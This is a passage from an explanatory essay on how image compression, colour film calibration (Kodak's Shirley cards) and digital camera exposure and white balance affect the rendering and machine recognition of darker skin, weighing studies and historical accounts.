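The texture survives only on the lighter skin. At quality 75, where the step is 8, the stored values are 2 and 1, so both textures survive. At quality 5, where the step is 160, both disappear. The mechanism would therefore affect different textures at different quality settings, and at high quality it would remove little. The effect also depends on how the camera exposed the face, since a brighter exposure would raise the value of 60.

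This mechanism is possible, but none of the studies below tests it directly. Researchers could easily do so by compressing photos of the same dark-skinned faces twice at equal file sizes, once with the usual quantization steps and once with smaller steps for dark blocks, and comparing the recognition errors.

### Face recognition on heavily compressed photos

In *Does lossy image compression affect racial bias within face recognition?*, Yucer, Poyser and colleagues (2022) measured how JPEG compression affects ArcFace, a widely used face recognition method. They trained it on photos of 28,000 people, 7,000 from each of four racial groups, and tested it on a separate collection called Racial Faces in the Wild. They compared results by visible features, including skin type on a six-point scale from lightest to darkest, rather than only by racial group. For each feature, they tested the system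 on 6,000 pairs of photos in which both faces had that feature. Half of the pairs showed the same person, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. In the last column, the researchers had also compressed the training photos to quality 5.

| Feature shared by both faces | Original photos | Quality 15 | Quality 10 | Quality 5 | Quality 5, compressed training photos |
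|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin type 2 | 96.3 | 90.0 | 86.0 | 68.5 | 85.9 |
| Skin type 5 | 94.9 | 86.0 | 80.2 | 60.3 | 77.0 |
| Skin type 6 | 94.8 | 86.6 | 79.4 | 61.8 | 77.7 |
| Straight hair | 94.1 | 86.7 | 82.0 | 66.2 | 79.7 |
| Curly hair | 93.2 | 82.4 | 75.8 | 59.5 | 73.3 |
| Monolid eyes | 93.3 | 83.4 | 77.3 | 63.2 | 77.0 |
| Other eyes | 94.4 | 86.7 | 81.1 | 65.3 | 78.6 |

According to the paper's summary, compression hurts accuracy for darker skin "by up to 34.55%". This figure is the total drop for skin type 5, in percentage points, between quality 95 and quality 5. Accuracy for type 2 fell by almost 28 points, so type 5 lost a little under 7 points more. Accuracy also fell more for faces with full lips or wide noses than for those with small lips or narrow noses. Many of these features occur together, so the comparisons can't show which of them caused the larger drops.

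The main benefit of training on compressed photos was higher accuracy for everyone. At quality 5, the system became much more accurate, but the gap between skin types 2 and 5 did not narrow. It was 8.1 points without compressed training photos and 9.0 with them. At quality 10, the gap fell from 5.8 points to 4.6, and at quality 15 it barely changed.

Compression also raised the false match rate. At quality 5, when one face in a pair of different people had type 5 skin, it rose by about 16 to 18 percentage points on average, whether or not the training photos were racially balanced. A system that controls access to a building would then let in many more strangers who share an authorized user's skin type or other features.

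### What chroma subsampling contributes

Yucer and colleagues repeated the quality 5 test without chroma subsampling. The standard deviation of the false match rate between features fell from 3.91 to 3.28 points. Their summary describes this as an improvement of up to 15.95 percent in the false match rate, but that figure is the reduction in its spread. With racially balanced and compressed training photos, the standard deviation fell from 0.91 to 0.81. Both results suggest that discarding colour makes the errors less equal between features.

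However, keeping full colour doubles the number of values that go into the later compression steps, which makes the file larger. Some of the benefit may come from the extra bytes. At a fixed file size, keeping colour leaves fewer bytes for brightness detail. Andreas (2026), in *Assessing Lossy Image Compression for Face Recognition*, looked for the best way to fit a face into 1,024 bytes. Converting photos to greyscale helped when the system compared only passport-style photos, but keeping the colour was essential when it also had to handle less suitable ones. These results measure overall accuracy, so they don't show which option is fairer.

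At quality 75, a much more ordinary setting, removing chroma subsampling changed little. When the researchers trained on racially balanced photos that they had also compressed, removing it reduced the spread in accuracy between features from 1.28 points to 1.18 and left average accuracy unchanged. When they did not compress the training photos, the spread was 1.31 points on both the compressed and the original test photos, so compression at quality 75 did not make this system less equal. Using the racially balanced collection was associated with a much larger drop in the spread, from 2.87 points to 1.31, although that comparison also involved a different version of the neural network.

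Most online photo collections contain JPEGs, so the "original" photos had probably lost some information before the experiment began. The study measures the effect of additional compression, not the total effect of JPEG compression.

I would not call chroma subsampling a strong example of a hidden value choice, because the default is based on a general property of human colour vision, not skin tone. A workable alternative does exist, and it may distribute errors more equally at very low quality. The better criticism is that face recognition systems do not process colour as human vision does, and probably few of their developers have checked whether the default suits them.

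### Fitting a face into a barcode

Some identity documents need to store a face in a printed barcode, which leaves room for about a kilobyte. In *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026), Hurtik and Sochor of the face recognition company Innovatrics compared codecs at 1,024 and 512 bytes per image. The images were 112 by 112 pixels, so these sizes are about 0.65 and 0.33 bits per pixel.

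A face recognition system's *equal error rate* is its error rate at the setting where it wrongly rejects matching pairs at the same rate as it wrongly accepts pairs of different people. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest equal error rates of a version of ArcFace among Asian, Black, Hispanic and White people in a collection of studio portraits.

| Codec | Gap at 1,024 bytes | Gap at 512 bytes |
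|---|---|---|
| No compression | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| JPEG-AI (neural) | 0.26 | 0.68 |
| WebP | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| HEIF | 0.51 | 8.35 |
| JPEG | 0.58 | 12.30 |
| JPEG 2000 | 3.62 | 9.93 |

Halving the file size from 1,024 to 512 bytes made the gap for JPEG about 21 times as large. JPEG's overall error rate also rose from 0.25 percent to 33.4 percent, so the pictures had become nearly useless for everyone. WebP and JPEG-AI kept the gap below one point at 512 bytes, so a developer can avoid most of this inequality by choosing one of them. Newer codecs are not always safer, though. HEIF is much newer than JPEG 2000 but did almost as badly at 512 bytes.

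Hurtik and Sochor's own codec had a gap of only 0.54 points at 512 bytes. They have an interest in their codec performing well, but the large differences between the other codecs do not depend on its result.

In a second collection, labelled by skin tone, errors did not increase steadily from light to dark. The darkest group, with five people, was one of the easiest to recognise, while a somewhat lighter group, with four, was the hardest. With so few people in each group, neither result is much evidence about skin tone in general.

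However, compression barely changed the differences between groups when Hurtik and Sochor set the acceptance threshold separately for each codec, so that one percent of all comparisons between different people gave a false match. JPEG 2000 mainly caused the system to reject more genuine matches. Resetting the threshold after changing codecs can therefore prevent some false matches, but it cannot restore the detail lost to compression.

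### Neural codecs that lighten skin

A neural codec can make a face look convincing with far fewer bits than JPEG needs, because it has learned what faces usually look like. During training it minimises

distortion + λ × bit rate,

where distortion measures how much the restored picture differs from the original, and λ sets how much distortion is acceptable to save a bit. If the bits run out, the codec has to fill in the rest from what it learned.

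*Gone With the Bits* (Qiu, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) tested nine neural codecs on 64-by-64-pixel images of faces, each 12,288 bytes uncompressed. It focused mainly on rates below 0.1 bits per pixel, or less than 52 bytes per face. At the lowest rates, around 0.02 bits per pixel, each face gets about 10 bytes.

To measure what the codecs lost, the researchers trained classifiers to recognise skin type, eye shape and other features. They compared the classifiers' accuracy on restored faces from four groups, labelled African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian in the test collection. They measured bias as the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy. For skin type, they counted an answer as wrong only if that type is rare in the person's group, so confusing types 5 and 6 in an African face did not count as an error.

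With all nine codecs, accuracy on skin type fell sharply for the African group as the bit rate decreased, but stayed fairly stable for the other groups. The restored faces often looked lighter. Eye shape was preserved least well in the Asian group. The three codecs that use diffusion, a method common in image generators, had the largest bias for skin type and the smallest for eye shape. HiFiC, which trains its decoder against a second network that learns to detect fakes, had the opposite pattern. A developer who checked only skin colour would choose HiFiC and miss its bias on eye shape.

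### Why distortion measures missed it

The usual measures of picture quality showed almost no difference between the groups. The most common one, PSNR, depends only on the mean squared error (MSE) of the pixels:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE).

An invented example shows how little PSNR can change when a codec alters skin colour. Suppose a codec blurs a face so badly that the mean squared error is 400, which gives a PSNR of 22.1 decibels. Suppose it also makes the skin, which covers half of the picture, 10 levels too light. If the two errors are unrelated, the lighter skin adds half of 10², or 50, to the mean squared error, and PSNR falls only to 21.6 decibels. Errors in the hair and background can easily hide a difference of half a decibel, but a person looking at a photo of a friend might well notice the lighter skin.

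SSIM, which compares local brightness, contrast and structure, was also nearly identical across groups. LPIPS, which uses a neural network to compare images more as people do, gave slightly worse scores for African faces, but the difference was much smaller than the visible change. Qiu and colleagues conclude that equal distortion is a poor test of fairness for these codecs.

Image quality measures can also fail to predict recognition errors. In the barcode study, neither PSNR nor LPIPS reliably predicted which codecs caused the most errors at 1,024 bytes. All the measures predicted this at 512 bytes, probably because the bad codecs were bad in every respect at that size.

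### Is the codec or the classifier at fault?

If the classifier wrongly labels blurry dark faces as light, a codec that only blurs them will appear to lighten them. Qiu and colleagues used human judgements to check this. They asked 100 people to label the skin types in 60 photos from the African group, and 100 to label them in versions restored from about 0.02 bits per pixel. People's accuracy was 32 percent lower on the restored versions, and they tended to see those faces as lighter, so the codec had changed the appearance of the skin.

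The classifier's accuracy fell even further. To find out why, the researchers blurred original photos without using a codec. The classifier then gave more than 30 percent of the African faces a skin type that is rare in their group, compared with no more than 6 percent in the other groups. The bias measured with the classifier therefore comes partly from the codec and partly from the classifier's own errors on blurred photos, so the human labels are better evidence about the codec.

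The human test was limited too, covering one codec at an extreme bit rate and only African faces, so it can't show how much worse people would have done on other groups. Blur may also make skin type harder for people to judge, even if the average colour is right.

It is also unclear how the classifiers were trained. The main text describes a single classifier for all bit rates, but an appendix describes training on restored pictures from each codec and bit rate separately. The difference matters because a classifier trained on blurry faces should be less easily confused by blur.

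### Balanced training data was not enough

The researchers first trained the codecs on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos in which more than 70 percent of the faces are white. Training on FaceARG, a racially balanced collection, reduced the bias for some codecs at intermediate bit rates, but not at the lowest ones. Training on FairFace, another balanced collection, did not reduce the bias and sometimes increased it. Qiu and colleagues suggest that FairFace's more varied poses may be partly responsible.

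They also suspect that balancing by race leaves skin types unbalanced within each group. In the African group of the test collection, 58 percent of the faces have skin type 5 and 39 percent have type 6. At low bitrates, a codec can lower its average error by moving type 6 skin towards the more common type 5. Training only on African faces helped one codec but made no significant difference to the others. When the researchers trained that codec only on African faces with type 6 skin, it restored this skin colour much better. Even then, the classifier labelled 30 percent of the type 6 faces as type 3, which fits its trouble with blur.

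Training data therefore explains part of the lightening, but using a separate codec for each skin type would be impractical, because few image collections have skin-type labels and each file would have to record which codec to use. It might be more practical to penalise changes in skin colour during training, so that the codec uses some of its few bits to preserve it.

### Do the results apply to everyday photos?

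Ten bytes per face is far below what an ordinary photo uses. In JPEG's own tests, viewers found compressed images excellent at 0.75 bits per pixel and could not distinguish them from the originals at 2.25. Given these tests and the results at quality 75, compression is unlikely to explain much of the difference in how well AI systems recognise light-skinned and dark-skinned faces in ordinary photos. Strong compression matters more where bandwidth or storage is scarce, as in barcodes or on very slow connections.

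The lightening may persist weakly at higher rates. At 0.65 bits per pixel, the more accurate version of Hurtik and Sochor's neural codec made the darkest third of faces 1.28 percent brighter, compared with 0.23 percent for the lightest third. The shift did not noticeably affect recognition, and it was much smaller in their simpler version. But it is in the same direction as in the experiments at very low rates, and a recognition test might not reveal it.

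There is little evidence on how current generative codecs affect skin tone. Qiu and colleagues tested nine designs, the newest from 2023, and retrained them all on small pictures of faces. JPEG-AI did well in the barcode study, but that study measured whether software recognised a person, not whether the face kept its colour. Codecs built on large image generators can invent more plausible detail than older ones, which could make their mistakes harder to spot. Whether they also lighten dark skin will depend on their training pictures and on how many bits they can use, so each codec needs to be tested separately.

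### The pictures that codecs are judged on

Engineers rarely compare how codecs perform across groups of people. For decades, many relied on the same few test pictures. The most famous, "Lena", is part of a 1972 *Playboy* photo of the Swedish model Lena Forsén, and it shows one light-skinned woman under one set of lights. Researchers at the University of Southern California scanned it in 1973, and it then appeared in many papers on image processing. In 2024, the IEEE Computer Society stopped accepting papers that use it, mainly because it came from *Playboy*.

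The Kodak set is larger, with 24 photographs that the company released in the 1990s. Papers on neural codecs still use it, including those that introduced several of the codecs in the experiments above. Most of the pictures show things like houses, boats and parrots. Only a few are close-ups of people, and those people are light-skinned, like the women on Kodak's calibration cards for colour film.

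A codec's score on this set is usually an average over all 24 pictures. If a change to the codec improves 21 of them by 0.2 decibels and makes three portraits worse by 1 decibel, the average still rises by 0.05 decibels, so the change looks like progress. If the change harmed only dark skin, the harm would not lower the score at all.

These pictures influence which codec designs researchers choose to publish and develop further. They should not be blamed for JPEG's tables, because the JPEG team describes using other test pictures and measuring the steps with wave patterns. Neural codecs also learn from far larger collections. To test how much the pictures affect researchers' choices, someone could rank the published codecs again on portraits with a wide range of skin tones, using a measure of skin colour as well as PSNR. If the ranking stayed the same, the narrow choice of test pictures would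 have done little harm.

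## How colour film was calibrated to light skin

For about forty years, photo laboratories in many countries set up their colour printers by looking at a portrait of a white woman. Kodak supplied the portrait, which technicians called a *Shirley card*. The muddy faces of dark-skinned people in old colour photos could result from the photographer's lighting and exposure, the film's ability to record dark tones, or the printer's settings. The card affected only the printer's settings, though popular accounts often blame it for the muddy faces.

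### Matching Kodak's print

In 1954 the US government moved to break up Kodak's monopoly on colour film, and Kodak agreed to stop including developing and printing in the price of a roll. Independent labs now needed a printer of their own. Ray DeMoulin, who ran Kodak's photo technology division, recalls in NPR's *How Kodak's Shirley Cards Set Photography's Skin-Tone Standard* (2014) that the company built a small one and sent labs a kit to go with it. The kit contained colour prints of a studio model named Shirley Page, and negatives of the same pictures. (NPR calls the negatives "unexposed", but this must mean undeveloped, since an unexposed negative has no picture on it.) A lab used the kit as follows:

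1. It developed Kodak's negative and made a print from it.
2. A technician compared this print with the one Kodak had made.
3. If the lab's print was too dark or too green, for example, the technician adjusted the printer and tried again.
4. Once the two prints matched, the lab printed its customers' film.

Bob Shanebrook, a former Kodak engineer, describes the Shirley negatives in a forum post, Shanebrook (2014), *NPR story on Kodak Shirley negatives*. Each set had a normal, an underexposed and an overexposed negative, with a reference print for each. Kodak took great care to use film and processing typical of what labs handled every day. From about 1990, it photographed the scene on large slide film, scanned the slide and wrote the picture onto negative film by machine, which made the sets more consistent.

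The 99% Invisible podcast episode *Shirley Cards* reports that most one-hour labs then ran everybody's film at the same settings because they competed on speed and price. Not every colour printer worked this way. Cho's *Darkroom Material* describes a father who learned the craft in Hong Kong, printed for the government of Alberta for over fifteen years and never used a Shirley card.

### What could the card do to a dark face?

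The Shirley card was meant to make one negative give the same print in every lab. As well as Shirley's face, it showed a grey scale and colour patches, and almost any face would have revealed a large error. The printer settings changed the overall brightness and colour of a print, so they didn't lighten everyone to Shirley's shade.

The harm was probably a subtler loss of detail and colour accuracy in dark skin. Photographic paper separates tones well in the middle of its range and poorly near black. If the settings place a light face in the middle, a dark face falls closer to black, where a cheekbone and the shadow beneath it may print as almost the same brown. A technician who looked only at light skin could also miss a colour fault confined to dark browns. This reasoning from how paper works does not establish how large the effect was. Someone could measure it by printing old negatives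 of dark-skinned people twice, with settings matched first to a light face and then to a dark one.

In ZUM's *A Matter of Skin* (2016), Lorna Roth, the Concordia University media scholar who did most of the original research on the cards, recalls a 1995 conversation with a man who had bought a Kodak photo lab. He told her that dark skin came out ashen or nearly black whatever calibration he tried, and that Kodak's documentation did not mention that skin tones vary. This is one man's experience, retold years later, but it suggests that the printer was not the main problem. If changing the calibration did not help, the detail was probably already missing from the negatives.

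That difference matters to the people in the pictures. If the printer settings were bad, anyone who kept the negative can have it printed again, but a new print can't recover detail that the negative never recorded.

### Two faces on one film

Film records only a limited range of brightness, called its *dynamic range*. Photographers measure this range in stops, and each stop is a doubling of light. In an invented example, one child's skin reflects eight times as much light as another's, a difference of three stops. The detail in each face runs from two stops below its average brightness to one stop above, and the film covers five stops. The table counts stops from the average brightness of the lighter face.

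| Exposure centred on | Film records | Lighter face (−2 to +1) | Darker face (−5 to −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter face | −3 to +2 | all three stops | only the brightest stop |
| Darker face | −6 to −1 | only the darkest stop | all three stops |

Each child would look fine in a separate portrait. Together they span six stops, so no exposure suits both.

Roth heard a similar account of school graduation photos that Kodak took in Rochester, New York, in the 1950s. When dark-skinned and light-skinned children shared a frame, the darker faces lost their contours and the lighter ones were overexposed. Individual portraits came out much better because the photographers knew how to compensate.

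The table is also symmetrical, so a narrow range does not favour light skin by itself. The photographer has to choose which face to centre the exposure on, and the film records the other poorly.

A wider range has a price, since a print can show only so much difference between black and white. On average,

contrast of the print = (stops between the paper's black and white) / (stops recorded from the scene).

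If the paper's white reflects 64 times as much light as its black, the paper has a range of six stops. A film that covers five stops of the scene gives an average contrast of 6/5 = 1.2, and one that covers seven gives 6/7 = 0.86. The second film would record both children, but the tonal differences within every face would be 29 percent smaller than with the first. Film designers can ease this trade-off by keeping more contrast in some tones than in others, but they have to choose which tones.

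The strongest part of the case for Kodak is that it would have gladly given its film more range if the technology had existed. An anonymous contributor to a forum thread, *Photographic film and white people and people of color*, makes this argument and adds that Kodachrome, the company's slide film, had no margin for error with anyone's skin. The source is weak, but the reasoning is sound, because white customers wanted more range too. Roth reports that Kodak developed Vericolor III, a professional film of the early 1980s, for weddings, where a white gown and a black tuxedo have to appear in the same picture.

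### Did the chemistry favour light skin?

Roth (2009) goes further in *Looking at Shirley, the Ultimate Norm*, claiming that film emulsions themselves had a "light-skin bias". Henning (2024) also finds cultural biases in photographic materials in *Photography's Other Sensitivities*, a study of the mid-twentieth-century British industry.

Roth, quoted by Priceonomics, wrote that film could have been more sensitive to "yellow, brown, and reddish skin tones". Brown is a dark orange or yellow, and both light and dark skin reflect red light best, so a film insensitive to those colours would have ruined white faces too. Roth's claim is more plausible if it means that Kodak's designers worked on separating light skin tones from each other and paid less attention to dark ones.

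In *Reproduction of Colors in Outdoor Scenes*, a paper from Kodak's research laboratories, Macadam (1954) measured how Kodachrome and some cinema prints reproduced skin, hair, grass and sky, and compared the measurements with people's judgements of quality. Kodak had to open up the printing business that same year. In an advertisement in the trade magazine Business Screen (1967), Kodak described how its cinematographer Earl Kage tested new motion-picture films. The usual plot was "pretty girl reclines on sofa and smiles on signal". Depending on the result, Kodak might change the film's speed or its dyes.

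The advertisement is good evidence that Kodak adjusted film chemistry to make a person look right on screen. It doesn't mention the woman's skin colour, but she was probably white, given the 1967 date.

Shanebrook writes that for films introduced after 2000, designers simulated the final picture on a computer, decided how they wanted it to look, and then calculated the chemistry to match. So physics did not determine the look of a film. But before simulation, by his account, Kodak had to make and coat a real emulsion to test each idea, which made every experiment expensive.

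### Lighting and exposure

Ibarionex Perello, a photographer who went to a Catholic school in Los Angeles in the 1970s, told 99% Invisible that in the individual portraits from picture day, light-skinned children looked like themselves but dark-skinned children looked far darker than in life. He thinks the photographer took one light reading in the morning and kept the same exposure all day.

Dynamic range is a poor excuse here, since these were individual portraits, and the Rochester photographers had coped with those twenty years earlier. Gordon Parks and other Black photographers also made excellent pictures of Black people with the same film as everyone else. But this skill took effort and money. In an essay that Roth quotes, the photographer Syreeta McFadden lists workarounds that a family with a cheap camera didn't have, including faster film, more expensive lenses and careful placing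 of the light.

Accounts of the Shirley cards often include a story about Polaroid. South Africa's apartheid government photographed Black people for their passbooks with a Polaroid camera that had a button to boost the flash. The artist Adam Broomberg, quoted by Priceonomics, said that black skin absorbs 42 percent more light and that the button boosted the flash by exactly 42 percent, which made him believe the camera was designed for this purpose. The government's use of the camera is well established, and protests by Polaroid workers helped end the company's business in South Africa in 1977. But 42 percent more light is almost exactly half a stop, a standard step on photographic equipment, so a half-stop boost would be 42 percent whether or not anyone had measured skin.

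### Chocolate, furniture and a dark horse

Roth interviewed technical staff at Kodak and at television networks in several countries. Many told her that science alone had determined the design of film, though some later acknowledged that cultural choices had played a part. Roth concluded, in a passage that Cho quotes, that changes to film had "never been issues of physics or chemistry exclusively".

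In these interviews, the executives said Kodak widened the range of browns in its film only after professional customers complained in the mid-1960s and 1970s. A chocolate company could not show the difference between milk and dark chocolate in its advertisements, and furniture makers found that wood grains and stains did not look true to life. Parents had already complained about the school photos, and people at Kodak had discussed those complaints. But Kage, by then a former manager of Kodak's research studios, told Roth that, as far as he knew, "it was never Black flesh that was addressed as a serious problem."

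The story is now widely told. *How 20th Century Camera Film Captured a Snapshot of American Bias* (Ramirez, 2020) repeats it, as do Priceonomics, 99% Invisible and Lewis, a Harvard professor. All of them draw on Roth's research, so they are not separate confirmations. The evidence is what a few Kodak employees, chiefly Kage and the executive Kathy Connor, remembered decades later. Nobody in these accounts names the chocolate company or cites a letter from it.

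Still, the recollections deserve some trust, since they do not make the people who offered them look good. They are also consistent with the product being photographed. A studio can light a box of chocolates however it likes, so the complaint must have been about the film's ability to distinguish one dark brown from another rather than its dynamic range. Portraits of dark-skinned people require the same ability.

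However, if the complaints began in the mid-1960s and the better films arrived in the 1980s, even Kodak's big customers waited well over a decade. The delay suggests both that the chemistry was hard to change and that parents had less influence than confectioners.

One detail has also become more certain in the retelling. In 1997 Richard Wien, who had managed the Kodak lab behind the new films, described the consumer film Gold Max as able to photograph "the details of a dark horse in low light". Roth suspected that this was a code for dark skin, while Ramirez states as fact that it "was code". The accounts also disagree about the film and its date. Priceonomics attaches the phrase to Kodacolor VR-G, from 1986, while Cho dates Gold Max to the late 1970s and Roth dates it to the 1990s.

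### Did Godard refuse Kodak film?

Many accounts also say that the French director Jean-Luc Godard refused to shoot on Kodak film in Mozambique because he considered it racist. NPR dates this to 1978 and Cho to 1977. Priceonomics specifies Kodachrome and says he "reportedly" refused it.

Godard did work in Mozambique. *Birth (of the Image) of a Nation* (Fairfax, 2010) describes his contract with the newly independent government to help set up its television service. He planned a series that would combine video, small-format film and mostly black-and-white photos. It was never finished, and Fairfax knows of no surviving footage. Godard published notes from his trip in August and September 1978, which include a complaint about video equipment rather than film. After trying to shoot in a market, he wrote that his material was not sophisticated enough to record the beauty of the colours.

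In a 1980 interview with Radio Mozambique, published in *Jean-Luc Godard* (Carvalho and Augusta, 2022), Godard remarked that an object made in America might not be equally good in Mozambique, but he did not mention Kodak. His reported refusal to use Kodak film would have been in character, and he may well have voiced it somewhere, but the anecdote is undocumented. Even if it were documented, it would show only what Godard thought of the film, not how the film performed.

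Adam Broomberg and Oliver Chanarin later used the "dark horse" phrase as the title of an exhibition, for which they took old Kodak film to Gabon. Ramirez presents their work as a test showing that the film could not handle the range of exposure. According to Cho, the film had long expired and produced one successful picture. Film loses shadow detail as it ages, so the result is weak evidence of how a fresh roll performed in 1960.

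### The later Shirleys

The early cards are the strongest evidence in this history because they survive. They show light-skinned women, and many carry the word "normal". "Normal" was also the technical name for a negative that was neither under- nor overexposed, and Shanebrook uses it in that sense. The word on the cards probably came from this usage, but that doesn't explain why every woman on the early cards was white.

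Kodak's staff remember more variety behind the scenes. Jim Lyon, who joined the company in the 1970s, told NPR that he began using Black models heavily in tests because he wanted film that reproduced everybody's skin properly. In *Kodak's Shirley*, a forum thread started by Brown, Shanebrook writes that the models changed over the years and that the negatives eventually showed several people with a range of skin tones. Another contributor, who says they are a former Kodak engineer, recalls dozens of test Shirleys, and lists a freckled redhead, a brunette from central Europe, an African American woman and Asian models. These accounts are also recollections, and most are undated.

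Roth dates Kodak's first multiracial reference cards for photo labs to 1996 and 1997. If Lyon's memory is right, Kodak had been testing with Black models for about twenty years by then. The cards showed an African, an Asian and a white woman, all with rather pale complexions, and they took a while to circulate, perhaps because labs were used to the old ones. Digital photography soon made the cards mostly obsolete, but in 2014 a Hollywood lab told NPR that a white Shirley from the 1980s still appeared in the Kodak software it used to reset its machines to neutral.

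### A harm that everyone could see

The usual commercial explanation is that the card matched the market, and Roth herself told NPR that most people who bought cameras in the 1950s were white. That explanation is weaker for the 1980s, since Everard Williams Jr., who worked in a one-hour lab then, recalls customers of every kind. Adding a second face to the card would also have had no downside for white customers, whereas a film with a wider range could have reduced contrast in everyone's photos.

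The card meets two of the three conditions for a value choice, since it had an obvious alternative and its makers gave light skin all the weight. It is unproven how different the prints would have been with the alternative. Better separation of dark browns in the film would clearly have helped dark-skinned people most, but it is uncertain when Kodak could have achieved it. If the chocolate story is true, it is the best evidence that Kodak gave some customers' browns more weight than others'. The school photographer's single light reading easily meets all three conditions, but Kodak did not set that default.

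Token counts are hidden from most of the people who pay for them, and a Telugu speaker has no English bill to compare with their own. Class photos showed light- and dark-skinned children in the same frame, so parents could see the difference. They complained in the 1950s, some forty years before the card changed. One reason the complaints achieved so little is that nobody outside the industry could tell which step had caused the problem. Many photographers blamed their own technique, according to Priceonomics, and Kodak's researchers blamed physics. Parents in 1955 could not have the same class photographed again on a different film, whereas anyone can now run the same sentence through two tokenizers and compare the counts.

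## Exposure, white balance and tone in digital cameras

In a digital camera, software controls most of what the photographer, film manufacturer and photo lab used to control. Dark skin reflects less light than light skin, so images of it contain more noise at the same exposure. This difference is physical, but the people who tune the camera decide how much it compensates, and tests of phones and webcams have found large differences between devices. Exposure also affects face recognition, although for some kinds of error the recognition software matters far more than the photo.

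### From light to picture

Before taking a photo, the camera sets the exposure, mainly through the shutter time. The later steps are fairly standard, and *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) describes them in roughly this order:

1. Subtract the reading that the sensor gives in complete darkness, and fill in faulty pixels from their neighbours.
2. Estimate full colour. Each pixel measures only red, green or blue, so the software works out the two missing colours from nearby pixels.
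3. Scale the three colours so that neutral surfaces look neutral under the lighting of the scene. This is *white balance*.
4. Convert the sensor's own colours to standard ones with a 3 by 3 matrix.
5. Squeeze the wide range of brightness in the scene into the narrower range of a screen. This is *tone mapping*.

According to *Towards Realistic Low-Light Image Enhancement via ISP Driven Data Modeling* (2025), imaging experts traditionally tune a camera's settings by hand, partly by eye, on a small set of images. The people in those images serve as the camera's reference for skin. The resulting settings may not suit software that analyses the pictures, such as face recognition.

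### Metering towards mid-grey

A light meter cannot separate the lighting from the subject, because it measures only their product:

light reaching the camera = illumination × reflectance.

A dark coat in the sun and a white shirt in the shade can give the same light meter reading. The traditional solution is to assume that an average scene reflects about 18 percent of the light, which looks roughly halfway between black and white, and to set the exposure so that the scene's average comes out as mid-grey.

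Suppose, for illustration, that one face reflects 36 percent of the light and another 6 percent. The difference is log₂(36/6), or 2.6 stops. When the exposure is correct for mid-grey, the lighter face is one stop above the middle and the darker one is 1.6 stops below it.

The table shows the effect of then underexposing the photo by one stop, which halves the light. It assumes that a pixel collects 10,000 photons (particles of light) from a perfectly white surface. Photons arrive at random, so a count of N typically varies by √N, and the signal-to-noise ratio is also √N. The pixel values, from 0 to 255, follow the usual brightness curve for image files.

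| | Lighter face, correct | Lighter face, one stop under | Darker face, correct | Darker face, one stop under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photons per pixel | 3,600 | 1,800 | 600 | 300 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 60 | 42 | 24 | 17 |
| Pixel value | 162 | 118 | 69 | 48 |
| Change from a shadow that dims the skin by 10% | 8 levels | 6 levels | 4 levels | 3 levels |

Underexposure lowers the signal-to-noise ratio of both faces by 29 percent, but the darker face started with a lower ratio. Its noise is now about 6 percent of its brightness, so the shadow under a cheekbone is less than twice as strong as the noise in a single pixel. On the lighter face, the shadow is still about four times as strong as the noise. JPEG compression can also remove the remaining three levels more easily.

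Ordinary scenes can cause exposure errors larger than one stop. If the two faces are in front of a white wall that reflects 80 percent of the light, and the meter reads mostly wall, the camera would cut the exposure by just over two stops. The lighter face would then have a pixel value of about 80 and the darker one about 31, which is close to black.

The sixfold difference in reflected light and the resulting noise are due to physics, but exposing for the wall or the lighter face is a choice, and sometimes a difficult one. In this example, bringing the darker face up to mid-grey takes three times as much light, which would push the lighter face to 108 percent of what the sensor can record and turn its brightest parts plain white.

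Designers can also reduce the noise. Phones often take a burst of frames, then align and merge them, a method that *Mobile Computational Photography* (2021) covers in its survey of phone cameras. Six merged frames would give the darker face 3,600 photons per pixel, as many as the lighter face gets from one. Capturing the burst takes longer than capturing a single frame, however, and people move during that time.

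Metering on the face alone would give every face the same mid-grey brightness, making lighter faces look too dark and darker faces too light. To avoid this, the camera needs a target brightness that depends on the person, and someone has to choose that target.

### Should the camera expose for the face or the room?

In *Evaluating Camera Performance in Face-Present Scenes with Diverse Skin Tones* (2024), Borek, Schwartz and Spooner compared three webcams by filming a dark and a light mannequin head beside a colour chart under identical lighting. They work for Imatest, a company that sells camera tests.

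One webcam ignored faces and exposed for the whole scene. The colour chart looked much the same with either head, but the dark head was severely underexposed. The other two webcams detected the face and brightened the picture when the face was dark, which exposed the head well but ruined some of the colours around it. On one of them, the chart's average colour error was 20 with the dark head and 3.5 with the light one, on a scale where errors above 5 are clearly visible.

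The researchers then used printed portraits of ten AI-generated faces, from very light to very dark, and added three phones. With darker faces, errors in the brightness of the face and the colours of the chart tended to be larger, and they varied more between devices.

An underexposed face should count more against a camera than a washed-out chart. The chart washes out because the camera exposes for the face, and most people on a video call would gladly accept that. The variation between devices is better evidence that tuning matters, since all six cameras captured the same faces in the same light. However, the paper does not name the cameras, and ink reflects light differently from skin.

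Engineers using traditional tools could easily miss the problem. The ColorChecker, a chart introduced in 1976 and still widely used, has 24 patches, including one for light skin and one for dark skin. Flat patches do not trigger face detection, so a camera can reproduce the chart well and still underexpose a person.

*Validation of Skin Tone Test Charts with Real Human Data* (Borek, Limbocker and Monk, 2026) tests whether printed faces are a good substitute for real ones by comparing photographs of ten people with photographs of life-size prints of them, taken under the same lights. In the unprocessed images, most prints matched the people acceptably. In the camera's finished JPEGs, the prints of the three people with the darkest skin matched less well, partly because printers reproduce dark, saturated colours poorly. Such prints therefore give engineers a less accurate guide to dark skin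 than to light skin. The study included only one person per skin tone, so it can't show how much the match varies within a tone.

### White balance and the average colour of a scene

Under a yellowish lamp, a white shirt sends yellowish light to the camera. White balance has to remove the effect of the lamp without removing the colour of the subject. A simple method called *Gray World* assumes that the colours in a scene average to grey. It leaves green alone and multiplies the other two colours by

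red gain = average green / average red, and blue gain = average green / average blue.

*Shallow camera pipeline for night photography rendering* (2022) uses this method for a first rough correction. It fails when skin fills much of the frame, because skin is never grey. In an invented example, a neutral wall with red, green and blue values of 40, 40 and 40 fills half the picture, and a face with values of 60, 40 and 30 fills the other half. The averages are 50, 40 and 35, so the method multiplies red by 0.8 and blue by 1.14 to match green. The face changes to 48, 40 and 34, which is much greyer, and the wall turns blue.

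This fault is not specific to dark skin. A darker face with values of 15, 9 and 6 would add less light to the average, so the method would cut red by only 11 percent instead of 20.

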